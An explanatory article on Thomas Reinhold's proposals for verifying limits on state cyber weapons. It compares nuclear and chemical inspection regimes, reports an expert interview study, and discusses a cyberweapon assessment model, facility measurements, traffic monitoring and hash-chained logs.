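# Thomas Reinhold on verifying limits on cyber weapons and military cyber activity

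## Who is Thomas Reinhold, and what does verifying an arms agreement involve?

Thomas Reinhold is a German computer scientist who works on arms control for cyberspace (computer networks, the hardware and software behind them, and the data they carry). He studies how states could check each other's compliance if they agreed to limit their cyber weapons, meaning software for damaging, disrupting or manipulating an opponent's computer systems, or to restrain what their armed forces and intelligence services do in foreign networks. No binding agreement of this kind exists, and no state has publicly adopted any of his proposals, which remain concepts and prototypes. He wrote most of them with co-authors, most often Christian Reuter, who supervised his doctorate at the Technical University of Darmstadt.

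Reinhold studied computer science and psychology at Chemnitz University of Technology, according to *Dr. Thomas Reinhold (PostDoc)*, his profile page at PEASEC (Science and Technology for Peace and Security), the Darmstadt research group he joined in 2018. Reuter holds the group's chair. When Reinhold joined, he had been a non-resident fellow of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg since 2010. He had also led the "Cyberpeace" campaign of FIfF, a German association of computer scientists for peace and social responsibility, from 2015 to 2017. Those earlier dates come from *Dr Thomas Reinhold*, his staff page at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF), which lists him as a researcher there since 2023. He works in CNTR, a research cluster on the natural and technical science of arms control that PRIF runs with the universities of Darmstadt and Giessen. The German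 Foreign Office is funding the cluster from 2023 to 2027, according to PRIF's *Technologien, die Erkenntnisse für die Sicherheitspolitik liefern* (2026). PEASEC now lists him as a former member, though he and Reuter still published together in 2026.

### The dissertation and its thesis

Reinhold sets out the programme most fully in his dissertation, *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace* (Reinhold, 2023), which he defended in September 2023. He asks how to develop measures that calm conflicts between states in cyberspace and bring cyber weapons under arms control. Most earlier research came from political science and dealt with security policy. In his judgement, it produced nothing that a treaty party could apply because it did not examine the hardware and software.

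Reinhold divides the problem into three questions. The first is which features of cyberspace make it hard to reuse the checks that states developed for nuclear, biological, chemical and conventional weapons. The second is which dangers from state activity in networks arms control could address. The third is which procedures that computer scientists already use for other purposes could serve as checks. Most of the technical novelty is in his answers to the third question, where he borrows methods from IT security and cryptography.

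Reinhold intends his proposals only for networks that a state directly controls and probably uses for operations abroad, in practice those of the military and the intelligence services. Monitoring everyone's traffic would catch more, but it would also create the kind of unlawful surveillance that he thinks would defeat the purpose. He accepts that the restriction limits what monitoring can detect. For instance, a state that works through contractors or criminal groups may leave few traces in its own military networks.

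All this rests on the optimistic idea that people can change how computer networks function, because people wrote every rule the networks follow. No treaty can change the physical laws that govern land, sea, air and outer space, but committees such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, continue to rewrite the rules of networks. Reinhold and Reuter (2024) conclude in *Verification in Cyberspace* that people could also adapt these rules, "at least in theory", to make military activity more transparent where an agreement needs it.

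Engineers could change a protocol, but the companies and governments that depend on it might not want to. Reinhold and Reuter don't rely heavily on this idea themselves. For the sake of political acceptance, their chapter concentrates on measurements that leave existing equipment and software unchanged. The idea is more useful as a reply to experts who consider cyber arms control unworkable or impossible, among whom Reinhold cites Burgers and Robinson (2018) and Perkovich and Levite (2017). If the obstacle lies in the design of the networks, people could at least in principle change it.

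### What an agreement would have to cover

A few terms from computer security recur in his work. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that somebody can use to break its security. An exploit is code or data that uses the flaw, often network traffic crafted to make the receiving system misbehave and let the sender past its protections. Once a flaw is public, defenders list it in shared databases and the maker can issue a fix. A zero-day is a vulnerability the maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. States keep some zero-days secret for their own use, and a collection of such vulnerabilities and exploits is called a stockpile.

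No definition of "cyber weapon" binds states. ESMT's *Sanction the use of cyberweapons, not the weapons themselves* (2024), a press release on an interview study by Reinhold, Helene Pleil and Reuter, lists the lack of uniform definitions among the main obstacles to cyber arms control. In *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace*, Reinhold and Reuter (2024) review some proposed definitions. Sommer and Brown (2010) start from ordinary weapons, which they describe as directed force, meaning that the user controls the release, can roughly predict the effect and is not harmed by it. Plenty of malicious software does not fit this description because it spreads to machines that nobody targeted. Other writers decide whether a program is a cyber weapon by its target, its purpose and the damage the attacker intended.

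Reinhold and Reuter see a practical problem with the second approach. Inspectors can assess the target and the damage only after someone has used the program, but arms control has to classify a weapon while it is still in storage. An inspector who finds a missile in a bunker, for example, doesn't need to know where its owner plans to fire it. Reinhold and Reuter therefore want a definition based on technical properties of the software, which an examiner could measure before it is used.

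Reinhold's dissertation gives 47 as the number of states such an agreement would concern. The figure comes from a 2013 survey by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, which counted states whose cyber security programmes gave the armed forces some role, a broad category that includes purely defensive work. The figure is also thirteen years old and almost certainly too low by now. Reinhold and Reuter describe a growing number of armed forces with dedicated cyber commands, and in 2016 NATO made cyberspace a domain of its collective defence, in which an attack can trigger the alliance's mutual defence clause. A firm current total would be hard to establish because governments do not publicise their offensive programmes.

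### Verification and the regimes around it

Arms control is broader than disarmament. According to Reinhold and Reuter, it aims to make war less likely, limit the damage if war comes, and save money on armament. An agreement can serve these aims without scrapping any weapons. Two rivals might even set a ceiling above what either owns and let each other build up to it, because a known limit worries them less than a secret build-up would.

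No authority stands above sovereign states to enforce the limits they agree on, so they have to check on one another or appoint someone to do so. The practical measures they use for this are called verification. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but contains no specific provisions for checking compliance. An attempt to add disclosure duties and inspections failed in 2001, and Reinhold and Reuter judge that the monitoring of compliance is still insufficient.

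Where states do provide for checks, the whole arrangement is a verification regime. Reinhold and Reuter break it down into these parts:

- the agreement itself;
- the specific rules under it, such as thresholds, instructions and forbidden activities;
- the practical measures that the parties, or a body that they appoint, may use to check compliance;
- optionally, an authority that decides whether a party has complied, and the consequences if it has not.

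The parties negotiate each of these, including what an inspector may open and photograph. Each measure is therefore narrow, covering one aspect of a weapon or technology and producing a result that an inspector can compare with a number or a list.

Nuclear inspections work this way. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 allows nuclear weapons only to states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, but it guarantees every party the right to civilian nuclear energy. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. This is the problem of dual use, in which the same goods serve civilian and military purposes. Inspectors therefore have to establish what a state does with machines it may lawfully own, not just search for forbidden ones.

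The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does that job through checks called safeguards. Agency staff enter nuclear and research facilities and count the equipment. They can shut down critical hardware and seal it so that they can detect tampering at the next visit. Cameras monitor the sites between visits. Staff also take samples of nuclear material and measure radiation at devices and sites. No single check would be enough, because inspectors can't tell from a count what a machine produced last month, or from a sample how many machines there are.

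Reinhold and Reuter use the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which took effect in January 2016, as their example. The deal let Iran enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and run no more than 5,060 centrifuges, the machines that do the enriching, at its Natanz plant. Inspectors could check the enrichment level by taking a sample and the number of centrifuges by counting them.

The deal has since ended. The United States left it in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In 2022 Iran took down cameras that the agency had installed under the deal. The United Nations sanctions that the deal had lifted returned in September 2025 at the urging of Britain, France and Germany. The agency detected and reported that Iran had exceeded the limits, including by enriching uranium up to 60 per cent, so the seals and samples were not to blame. But verification can only detect violations,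 and even that depends on the inspected state's continued consent. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from the VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna, makes the general point that law and politics, as well as technology, shape verification.

Chemical weapons pose the same dual-use problem on a larger scale, since a whole civilian industry handles materials that could be used to make them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the weapons outright and requires members to declare their stocks and destroy them under international supervision. To check compliance, its members founded a separate body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Its inspectors visit industrial plants and civilian and military laboratories, monitor the production of critical chemicals, count materials and equipment, take samples, and look for prohibited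 means of delivery.

A dedicated verification annex sets out in detail who may carry out which task, which measuring procedures inspectors may use, how they collect, handle and analyse samples, and how they report the results. These rules matter because a state that could dispute how a sample reached the laboratory could also dispute the finding. Not every member had destroyed its stocks by the 2012 deadline, and the organisation did not report the destruction of all declared stockpiles until the summer of 2023. That report would not cover any stocks a state had concealed.

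Only a few arms control treaties with formal verification regimes remain in place, according to CNTR's *Virtual Book Launch* (2026), which announces the cluster's yearly report. The report looks at verification "with and without treaties". New START, the last treaty that capped the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, lost its inspections in 2023, when Russia suspended its participation and Washington revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It expired on 5 February 2026, as the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) records. Reinhold is thus designing checks for a new domain while states are abandoning them in older ones. This suggests it may be a long time before anyone tries his checks, though it is little evidence of whether they would work.

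### Four kinds of restriction, four kinds of check

Reinhold and Reuter summarize the established arms control regimes using a scheme from Götz Neuneck, a German physicist and peace researcher, to find out what might carry over to computer networks. Agreements differ widely in detail, but each contains at least some of four kinds of restriction, and every kind has its own method of verification.

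An agreement may permit or forbid certain items in certain locations. Inspectors locate and monitor the items on the ground or from above, using aerial and satellite photographs and sometimes X-ray or ultraviolet images. The 1992 Treaty on Open Skies, for example, lets members fly defined routes over one another's territory and photograph military installations.

An agreement may limit the **number** of items a state possesses, or ban them altogether. Inspectors count and catalogue what they find. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe capped heavy weapons, and large reductions followed. Russia withdrew from the treaty in 2023.

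Under a **physical threshold**, a state may own an item, but some physical, chemical or biological property of it must stay within a set value. Inspectors measure the property or estimate it by scientific means. Under Iran's 3.67 per cent enrichment limit, for example, Iran could legally hold uranium, but enriching it above that level was a breach.

States may also restrict the transfer of goods to others and check compliance by regulating trade and tracing exports. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states share data on their trade in sensitive goods and maintain national export controls. Since 2013, its control lists have included some software for breaking into computers.

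Real agreements combine these kinds of restriction. The Iran deal limited where Iran could enrich uranium, with how many machines and to what degree, and put its nuclear imports under supervision. Reinhold and Reuter use the scheme to show that the checks assume an object that sits in one place, that an inspector can count or measure, and that has to cross a border to reach a new owner. Software meets hardly any of these conditions, and they consider the threshold the only promising model for cyberspace among the four kinds of restriction.

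## Why do nuclear and chemical inspection methods fail for code?

Unlike uranium or nerve agent, software can be copied, which alone defeats restrictions on where a state keeps its weapons and how many it owns. Restrictions on transfer fail mainly because soldiers, criminals and security companies all use the same goods.

### Location and number

A rule about location only works for things that stay in one place. Data is always stored on some machine in some country, but cloud services copy it between data centres to keep it available, or split it into parts and store them on different machines. Inspectors would learn little from watching the computers themselves, even though hardware can be located, because a computer running forbidden software looks the same from outside as one running lawful software.

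So the inspectors would have to search the disks, and encryption makes that harder. Reinhold and Reuter give the example of a hidden volume. A user can create an encrypted container, which looks like random data to anyone without the password. The encryption program also fills the unused part of the container with random data. The owner can then put a second encrypted container in that unused part, with a different password. When an inspector demands access, the owner hands over only the first password, and the inspector finds some unremarkable files and what appears to be empty space.

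Reinhold and Reuter write that only insiders with the right software and passwords can detect a hidden volume. That claim is slightly too strong, since an examiner with copies of the same disk from two dates may notice that the "empty" space has changed. But a state that expects inspectors can also keep its exploits on a disk they never see.

Some computer scientists are more hopeful about searches. In *Challenges in Monitoring Cyberarms Compliance*, Rowe, Garfinkel and colleagues argue that cyber weapons differ significantly from other software, especially during development, and that new tools for summarizing a disk's contents can locate likely weapons quickly. They propose, among other uses, examining computers seized during or after a war, when the owner may have had no time to hide anything. In a peacetime inspection, the owner usually knows who is coming and what they want to see, and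 so can hide weapons beforehand. A search could still catch a careless state, but an inspector who finds no weapons can't conclude that the state has none.

Limits on the number of cyber weapons fail because copies of software are perfect and cost almost nothing. Suppose a treaty allows each side fifty exploits. An inspector who finds fifty files can't tell how many others exist, and watching an officer delete one doesn't prove it is gone, because there may be a backup. Counting hardware instead would reveal little, because an army's servers are much the same as a bank's.

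Even an honest count might not reassure anyone. Lawfare's *On Cyber Arms Control* points out that nuclear rivals built up their arsenals in response to each other, whereas states collect as many zero-days as they can regardless of how many the other side has. A ceiling works partly by reassuring rivals who track each other's arsenals, so a ceiling on zero-days might not have that effect.

### A banned chemical and a banned exploit

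Suppose a treaty bans the nerve agent sarin, and inspectors visit a chemical plant that a state has declared. They know which chemicals the plant should be making and in what amounts. They can compare the raw materials that went in with the products that came out, and take samples from the pipes and the waste. If a laboratory finds sarin in a sample, the inspectors have strong evidence of a violation.

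If a treaty banned a particular exploit, inspectors visiting a military cyber unit would need to know what to look for. A digital fingerprint of the file would miss any version with even one changed line. A description of the underlying flaw would work better, but if the flaw is a zero-day, the description would reveal it to every party to the treaty. The inspectors would also have no raw materials or waste to examine, only laptops, staff and an internet connection, which the unit would also need for lawful work. If they did find the exploit, the commander could say that the unit uses it to test the army's own defences, which may well be true.

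Reinhold and Reuter make the same point about penetration-testing tools, which security staff use to find weaknesses by attacking their own systems. Finding such a tool on a military machine doesn't prove a violation, because a competent defender would have one too. They say custom software written solely for attacks may be an exception, but that the great majority of recent attacks, including those attributed to states, used off-the-shelf tools. As an example, they cite the telecoms company Verizon's yearly report on data breaches, which is mostly about crime and so is weaker evidence of what armed forces do.

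But chemicals are dual-use too, so dual use can't be the whole explanation. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with dual use through its general purpose criterion. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

Chemical inspections depend heavily on the condition about quantity. Inspectors can't see a state's intentions, but they can see that a warehouse full of nerve agent is more than it needs to test gas masks. The convention caps each member's holdings of the most dangerous listed chemicals at one tonne. But no amount of code is suspicious, because the same copy a tester uses to check one server could be used just as well to attack ten thousand.

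One of the ten experts interviewed for *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control* (Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter, 2023) said that most military chemical programmes have to produce hundreds or thousands of tons of agent and fill it into munitions, which gives inspectors plenty to look for. A cyber programme, the expert said, "could literally be one laptop". Code is closer to a pathogen, which a laboratory can grow in large quantities from a small sample, and the treaty on biological weapons has never had inspections.

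Declared plants give chemical inspectors a second advantage, because the inspectors know where to go and can come back. The chemical convention also provides for managed access, which lets the host of an inspection shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. For example, a company can cover a control panel and still let inspectors take a sample. On a computer, the folder the host wants to keep private may be the one that holds the exploit.

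The difference matters least for samples. Examiners can analyze a program in great detail, and every laboratory can have an identical copy. This shows them what the program can do but not what its owner meant to do with it, and there is no quantity from which they could guess the owner's intent.

Chemical inspectors also benefit from their treaty's wide membership. It had 193 member states in December 2025, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*, so few countries remain where a government could store the weapons outside the rules. Under a cyber agreement among a few dozen states, inspectors would have no access to servers in other countries.

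A second project, which compared chemical and cyber weapons directly, also used the interviews. PEASEC lists no paper from it among Reinhold's publications for 2024 and 2025, but the appendix that Reinhold and colleagues published with the first study contains the questions and some of the answers. One answer is that chemical and cyber attacks are alike because both are covert, victims notice them late, and it is hard to prove who was responsible. Another is that the general purpose criterion is the only practical way to frame a ban in cyberspace, although purpose is hard to determine. The appendix also includes an objection that the criterion is useless unless investigators can find the perpetrators.

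### Transfers and thresholds

States have tried to control the transfer of intrusion software through the Wassenaar Arrangement's 2013 export rule. Britain and France negotiated the rule after human rights groups protested against the sale of surveillance technology to repressive governments, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity industry remains concerned over Wassenaar Arrangement* reports that the intended targets included the companies FinFisher and Hacking Team.

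The rule defines intrusion software as software designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that either extracts data or changes how the system normally behaves. Plenty of legitimate security research involves such software. According to the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the controls apply to the platforms that command and deliver intrusion software and to the technology for developing it, but not to the software itself. In export law, "technology" includes know-how, so a researcher might have needed a licence to explain a new flaw to a software maker abroad, even though flaws get fixed through such reports.

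When the American government proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, the security industry protested loudly. The government then declined to implement the controls and promised to seek their deletion, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States update*. It got a narrower text instead, and since December 2017 the controls on technology have exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response, according to The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017). Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who took part in the talks, wrote in The Hill that every other member had already implemented the 2013 controls by then. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export controls on cybersecurity items revised* explains that the American rules took effect in March 2022, with an exception that allows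 exports to most destinations.

The rule survived, but the United States took more than eight years to apply it, and the members had to exempt two activities in which defenders share knowledge of attacks. It is also a limited test of verification, because each member licenses its own exporters and none has a right to inspect another. The rule can hinder a company that sells openly, but it does not affect an exploit that an army develops and keeps in its own country.

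Reinhold and Reuter accept that a government can still refuse to sell hardware to a particular state for political reasons. That decision is based on the buyer, so the government doesn't have to tell civilian goods from military ones.

The remaining option is a threshold, which Reinhold and Reuter would apply to the extent of use. A state may have the computers, the staff and even the attack tools, and it complies as long as some measure of its activity with them stays below an agreed limit. Inspectors then don't need a complete inventory or a way to tell good software from bad. The threshold is in effect a substitute for the tonnage that helps chemical inspectors. However, a serious attack may involve very little measurable activity, such as when it is carried out from a single laptop.

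### What ten experts told Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter

Reinhold and colleagues ran the interview study to find out whether specialists saw the same obstacles to cyber arms control that the academic literature describes. They held the ten interviews online in December 2021 and January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The experts came from Germany, the United States and Switzerland. Some were researchers in arms control or cyber security, and others worked on policy. The team sorted the anonymised transcripts by topic, starting with 13 categories from the literature and adding six along the way. The study lacked a common check for this kind of analysis, in which a second person codes the material independently.

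The experts cited states' lack of interest in an agreement and the lack of definitions much more often than any other obstacle. More than half raised definitions as a problem, and one rejected the word "cyberweapon" because "it's just a script". On political will, the experts described governments that were still finding out what cyber tools could do for them and feared that a rival would sign a treaty and then cheat. They gave this obstacle more weight than the literature does, and much of that literature dates from 2001 to 2016.

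The experts tended to raise verification and dual use only when the interviewer asked how an agreement would work in practice. Still, they thought states would probably refuse any agreement without working checks. Those checks would have to be extremely intrusive. Inspectors would see how a state defends its networks and could use what they learned to spy on it. One expert at a political institution complained that opponents of cyber arms control always bring up the impossibility of verifying it.

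Reinhold and colleagues therefore conclude that weapon controls and other technical regulation won't work, and that states should prohibit certain uses instead. One expert suggested that the states with cyber capabilities agree on acceptable targets. A ban on attacking hospitals, for example, needs no definition of a cyber weapon and doesn't go out of date when the software changes.

The proposal is sensible, but the interviews support it less than they appear to. The interview guide included an explanation of the general purpose criterion and a question about whether a similar focus on purpose could work for cyberspace, so the interviewers may have prompted some of the answers. Another question moved from the main challenges to "the unsolvable problems". Reinhold and colleagues also compared the answers with literature partly written by some of the same experts. They acknowledge this overlap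 and say that ten opinions don't amount to an expert consensus.

A ban on uses also changes what verification has to do. Nobody can detect a breach until an attack has begun, and investigators then have to work out who was behind it, so the study calls for an independent and credible body to do this. This is hard to reconcile with Reinhold and Reuter's wish for a technical definition that examiners could apply to a weapon still in storage. Such a definition has little point if the study is right that technical regulation can't work at all, though that conclusion is too sweeping if Reinhold's technical proposals do work.

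### Is cyber arms control possible at all?

Some sceptics think trying to verify limits on cyber weapons is hopeless. New Paradigms Forum's *Controlling Cyber Threats* argues that even "nightmare scenario" would understate the difficulty, because an inspector can detect code only by getting into the memory of each machine that holds it. In *Keep Dreaming*, Burgers and Robinson describe a growing belief that attack is the best form of defence in cyberspace. A government that believes this will see a limit on its offensive tools as a threat to its own security, however good the inspections are.

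The lack of a cyber treaty is weak evidence that code is technically hard to inspect, because politics can stop verified agreements even where inspection methods exist. Across all fields of arms control, Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, although inspectors still knew how to count missiles.

Reinhold has opposed the sceptics for years. His essay *Myth #11* (Reinhold 2019), published in a collection on internet myths, has their claim as its title. In the interview study, Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter respond to the ten experts' pessimism by pointing out that most of them had a background in political science and only a few in science or technology. They suggest that this may have led the experts to misjudge what is technically feasible and to repeat pessimistic views from elsewhere.

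This point has some merit. About ten years before the study, many people thought it was impossible to trace a cyberattack to its source, but investigators now do so regularly. Rowe and colleagues, who work on digital forensics, are also more hopeful about finding cyber weapons than the interviewees were.

But this reply is only partly convincing, because the technical facts that troubled the experts, such as free copying and dual use, are the same ones that Reinhold and Reuter, both computer scientists, describe in their own chapter. The experts also raised political will more often than verification, and political scientists are the right people to ask about that. The study doesn't compare the answers of the technically trained experts with those of the others, so we don't know whether training made a difference. If Reinhold discounts the experts' pessimism about verification, he also weakens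 the study's conclusion, since that pessimism is a large part of its case for regulating how cyber tools are used and not the tools themselves.

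## What could inspectors measure instead?

Reinhold and Reuter propose that inspectors examine the software before anyone uses it, measure the buildings where a military cyber unit works, and monitor the data that enters and leaves its networks.

### The software

In *Towards a Cyberweapons Assessment Model* (2021), Reinhold and Reuter try to give the technical definition of a cyberweapon that they think arms control needs, without guessing the owner's intent. After a cyberattack, security companies publish reports on the software used, including the flaws it exploited and the code it shares with earlier programs. Most of these features were already in the program before the attack, so an examiner with access to the code could have found them then.

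The model has 16 parameters, ranging from how the developers built and stored the program to the harm its use could cause. For each parameter, the examiner answers "yes", "no", "partially" or "unknown". The answers help the examiner place the program on seven scales, which Reinhold and Reuter call indicators, but the model produces no overall score. To judge the quality of a program's means of breaking in, for example, the examiner checks whether the program has a modular design, whether it contains code written for a specific target, whether its owner can update its exploits, and how much time a defender would have to react.

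Reinhold and Reuter tried it on two programs they expected to count as cyber weapons and one they did not. The first, Stuxnet, was discovered in 2010 and sabotaged the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. The second, Triton (also called TRISIS), was found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 and could disable the system that shuts the plant down in an emergency. The third, Emotet, was criminal software that spread mainly through infected email attachments, and its operators sold access to the computers it had taken over. The table compares the findings on Stuxnet and Emotet. In the table, "payload" means the part of a program that produces its effect.

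| Indicator | Stuxnet | Emotet |
|---|---|---|
| Means of spreading | Spreads automatically until it reaches a specific target | Spreads as widely as it can |
| Autonomy | Built-in rules recognise the target and start the payload | Mostly automatic, with nobody steering it on single machines |
| Human control | Limited contact with its operators, and a faulty automatic stop | No means of containing the spread |
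| Supporting infrastructure | Can work without its control servers | A network of hijacked computers delivers payloads and collects data |
| Quality of the break-in | Several zero-days and detailed knowledge of the target | Known flaws and deceptive emails |
| Direct effect | Payload written for one line of industrial hardware | Interchangeable payloads, which it can download later |
| Unintended effects | Probably tested in a dedicated facility | No safeguards against unintended harm |

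Reinhold and Reuter classify Stuxnet and Triton as cyber weapons and Emotet as closer to "digital vandalism". Their classifications match the prevailing public view, but this is weak support for their model because they chose well-known cases and already knew the accepted answers. They describe the exercise as an illustration and leave systematic testing to later work.

It is also unclear how to get from the seven scales to a verdict on whether something is a weapon. Stuxnet ran largely by itself and people operated Triton by hand, so the two confirmed weapons are near opposite ends of the autonomy scale. Reinhold and Reuter say that law and politics will shape the final decision, and that states will probably set different thresholds.

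The model still depends partly on intent. One parameter is whether the developers built the program to serve strategic goals, including in future conflicts, which an examiner can't determine from the code. Others concern the owner's conduct, such as whether the owner kept the payload in a secure store. The answer to that question was "unknown" for both Stuxnet and Triton.

A more serious problem is that the model treats precision as a sign of a weapon. Emotet could cause damage, and in at least one reported case an infection made hardware overheat, but Reinhold and Reuter exclude it largely because it wasn't tailored to a target. They think this presumably rules out NotPetya too, a destructive program that spread around the world in 2017, partly by using an exploit that had originally belonged to the US National Security Agency. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military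 for NotPetya. A definition that leaves it out would be an odd basis for arms control, since a state could escape the limits by making its software less precise.

The model also depends on access to technical documentation and samples of the code. Reinhold and Reuter have in mind export authorities, which can demand both from a company that wants a licence. A government could also use the model internally when deciding whether to keep a vulnerability secret or report it to the maker. But an army that develops its own exploits has no reason to hand them to a foreign examiner, so the model is better suited to regulating trade than to inspecting arsenals.

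### The facility

In their chapter on verification, Reinhold and Reuter list five things that inspectors could measure from outside the computers, without seeing any code: power, cooling, network bandwidth, the number of links to outside networks, and the staff who maintain the systems. Data centres already record most of the technical values for their own operations. The values are rough, but a state would find them hard to disguise, and readings taken over time could reveal that it is building up a new cyber unit.

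A building's power supply limits how much equipment it can run, and its current power consumption indicates how much is running. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so inspectors can make the same estimates from the cooling system, which would have to remove the heat even if a state hid a generator.

Bandwidth is the amount of data a connection can carry per second. Extra bandwidth suggests that the unit expects to move more data, and a jump in actual traffic means it is already doing so, perhaps because it is copying files from a foreign network. A new link to an outside network matters because any traffic monitoring would have to cover it too. More maintenance staff usually means more machines. All of these changes can have innocent causes, such as a new payroll system or a move from another site, so they give inspectors a reason to ask questions but don't prove a violation.

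Investigators have used such evidence before. Reinhold and Reuter cite the security company Mandiant's 2013 report on Unit 61398, a Chinese army unit that Mandiant held responsible for many hacks of American companies. Mandiant used the growth of bandwidth and other infrastructure in the area to support its conclusion about where the unit worked. (The chapter places the unit in Beijing, but Mandiant located it in Shanghai.) Unlike inspectors looking only at a power meter, however, Mandiant's analysts already had a suspect.

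Fixed limits on a facility also loosen as hardware improves. Reinhold and Reuter give the example of a facility with a 10-kilowatt cap on its power supply, which allows much more computing after several years than at the start. They don't calculate the effect, but it is easy to estimate. Suppose that each server uses 500 watts, including its share of the cooling, so that the cap allows 20 servers. Suppose also that the computing work done per watt doubles every three years, a pace chosen here to keep the arithmetic simple. After t years, the facility can do 2^(t/3) times as much computing as at the start:

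| Years after the agreement | Computing power under a fixed 10 kW cap | Cap needed to keep computing power constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 10 kW |
| 3 | 2× | 5 kW |
| 6 | 4× | 2.5 kW |
| 9 | 8× | 1.25 kW |

After nine years, the facility could do the work of 160 of the original servers without using more power. The parties could write a falling cap into the treaty, but they would have to guess the pace of improvement in advance. Other fields of arms control have the same difficulty, and it is sometimes worse. PRIF Blog's *Emerging Technologies* (2026) reports that innovation cycles for drones have shrunk from years to weeks.

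Even a cap that was updated as hardware improved would miss many attacks, because they need little computing power. A hundred laptops using 100 watts each could run within the 10-kilowatt limit. A cap would do more to restrict work that needs many machines, such as guessing passwords by brute force or searching large amounts of stolen data.

Some newer work on verification could help inspectors measure facilities. The *CNTR Monitor 2026*, "Verification in an Era of Rapid Technological Change", was co-edited by Malte Göttsche and comes from the research cluster where Reinhold works. PRIF's announcement highlights its coverage of satellite images, artificial intelligence for sorting and evaluating data, quantum sensors, and methods for tracing genetically modified material to its origin. The announcement does not list computer networks, so it does not directly support or revise Reinhold's approach.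 But satellite images could show outdoor cooling units and new power lines even if a state refuses to admit inspectors.

PRIF also stresses that researchers must develop and test such technologies until they are reliable, trustworthy and suitable for inspections. Reinhold and Reuter's facility measurements don't yet meet that standard. Engineers can measure power and bandwidth, but nobody has shown which readings would distinguish an offensive cyber unit from an ordinary military data centre. The chapter contains no proposed limits apart from the 10-kilowatt illustration.

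### The traffic

Traffic reveals more because it shows what a unit does with its computers. If a unit sends an exploit from the military network to a foreign electricity company, it can't plausibly claim to be testing the army's own defences. Monitoring traffic therefore partly solves the dual-use problem.

The least intrusive version records only connection metadata, which is the sender's and recipient's network addresses, the time, and the amount of data. Reinhold and Reuter compare this to the labels and date stamp on an envelope. Network equipment already processes this information to deliver the data, so inspectors would only need to have it logged where the military network meets other networks.

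Metadata can still expose more than a state wants to reveal. An address may identify a particular machine, so Reinhold and Reuter suggest storing only the part that identifies the network. Suppose that in the internet address 203.0.113.77, the first three numbers identify the network and the last, which can range from 0 to 255, identifies the device. The log would then store 203.0.113.0, which could stand for any of 256 addresses. An inspector could still see that a computer on that network contacted a foreign network at three in the morning and received 40 gigabytes, but not which one.

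Cutting off more of the address protects more secrets but makes the log less useful. With only the first two numbers left, an entry could refer to any of 65,536 addresses. Even removing only the last number could leave inspectors unable to tell who received the traffic, because a hospital and a bakery may rent servers on the same network. If the treaty forbids attacks on hospitals, inspectors would need the recipient's full address.

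Inspectors could also look for the use of anonymisation services such as Tor, which sends a connection through a series of servers so that the final recipient can't see where it came from. The user's computer still has to connect to an entry server, and inspectors can find that connection in a log kept at the edge of the military network if they recognise the server's address. Reinhold and Reuter say that statistical analysis of traffic patterns can often detect Tor even when it imitates ordinary encrypted web traffic. Neither method shows what the user did through Tor, which also has legitimate uses. An agreement could therefore ban such services on the monitored networks, so that using them at all would be a breach.

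The most intrusive check is to search the content of the traffic for exploits. Defenders already do this to detect incoming attacks, using public lists of known vulnerabilities, and inspectors would use the same tools to detect outgoing ones. Reinhold and Reuter expect this to be useful because most attacks exploit known flaws. But an attacker can encode or encrypt an exploit so that common detection tools miss it. To read encrypted traffic, inspectors would need the keys, which would also let them read everything else the unit sends, including secrets unrelated to the treaty. A state is unlikely to allow such access to its intelligence service's networks.

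These checks work only on links where inspectors have installed a monitor. An officer could take a laptop to a hotel and attack from there. An officer could also use an ordinary-looking encrypted connection from the military network to a rented server abroad, then attack the real target from that server. The metadata would show the connection to the server but not the attack that follows. Reinhold and Reuter acknowledge that monitoring can be circumvented and manipulated, and they leave the remedies to future research.

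### Protecting the log

The inspected state would hold the log and have a motive to change it, so Reinhold and Reuter propose a tamper-evident log, which uses a cryptographic hash function to tie each entry to the one before it. The function, written H, turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good function, finding two different inputs with the same hash would take impractically long.

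The rule for building the log is:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

The log starts with an agreed value, h(0). When the first connection is recorded, the computer combines h(0) with entry 1 and calculates the hash h(1). It then combines h(1) with entry 2 to get h(2), and so on, so each hash depends on every entry up to that point. If an officer later changes the time in entry 2, an inspector who repeats the calculation gets different values for h(2) and every hash after it. These don't match the stored hashes, so the inspector knows that someone has changed the log.

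Reinhold and Reuter overstate what this technique, which blockchains also use, can do when they write that it "prevents any alteration of stored data". The officer can change entry 2 and then recalculate every later hash, which takes an ordinary computer less than a minute even for millions of entries. The new log is internally consistent, so an inspector who sees only this version can't tell that it replaced another. Digital signatures don't solve the problem if the state also controls the key used to sign the entries.

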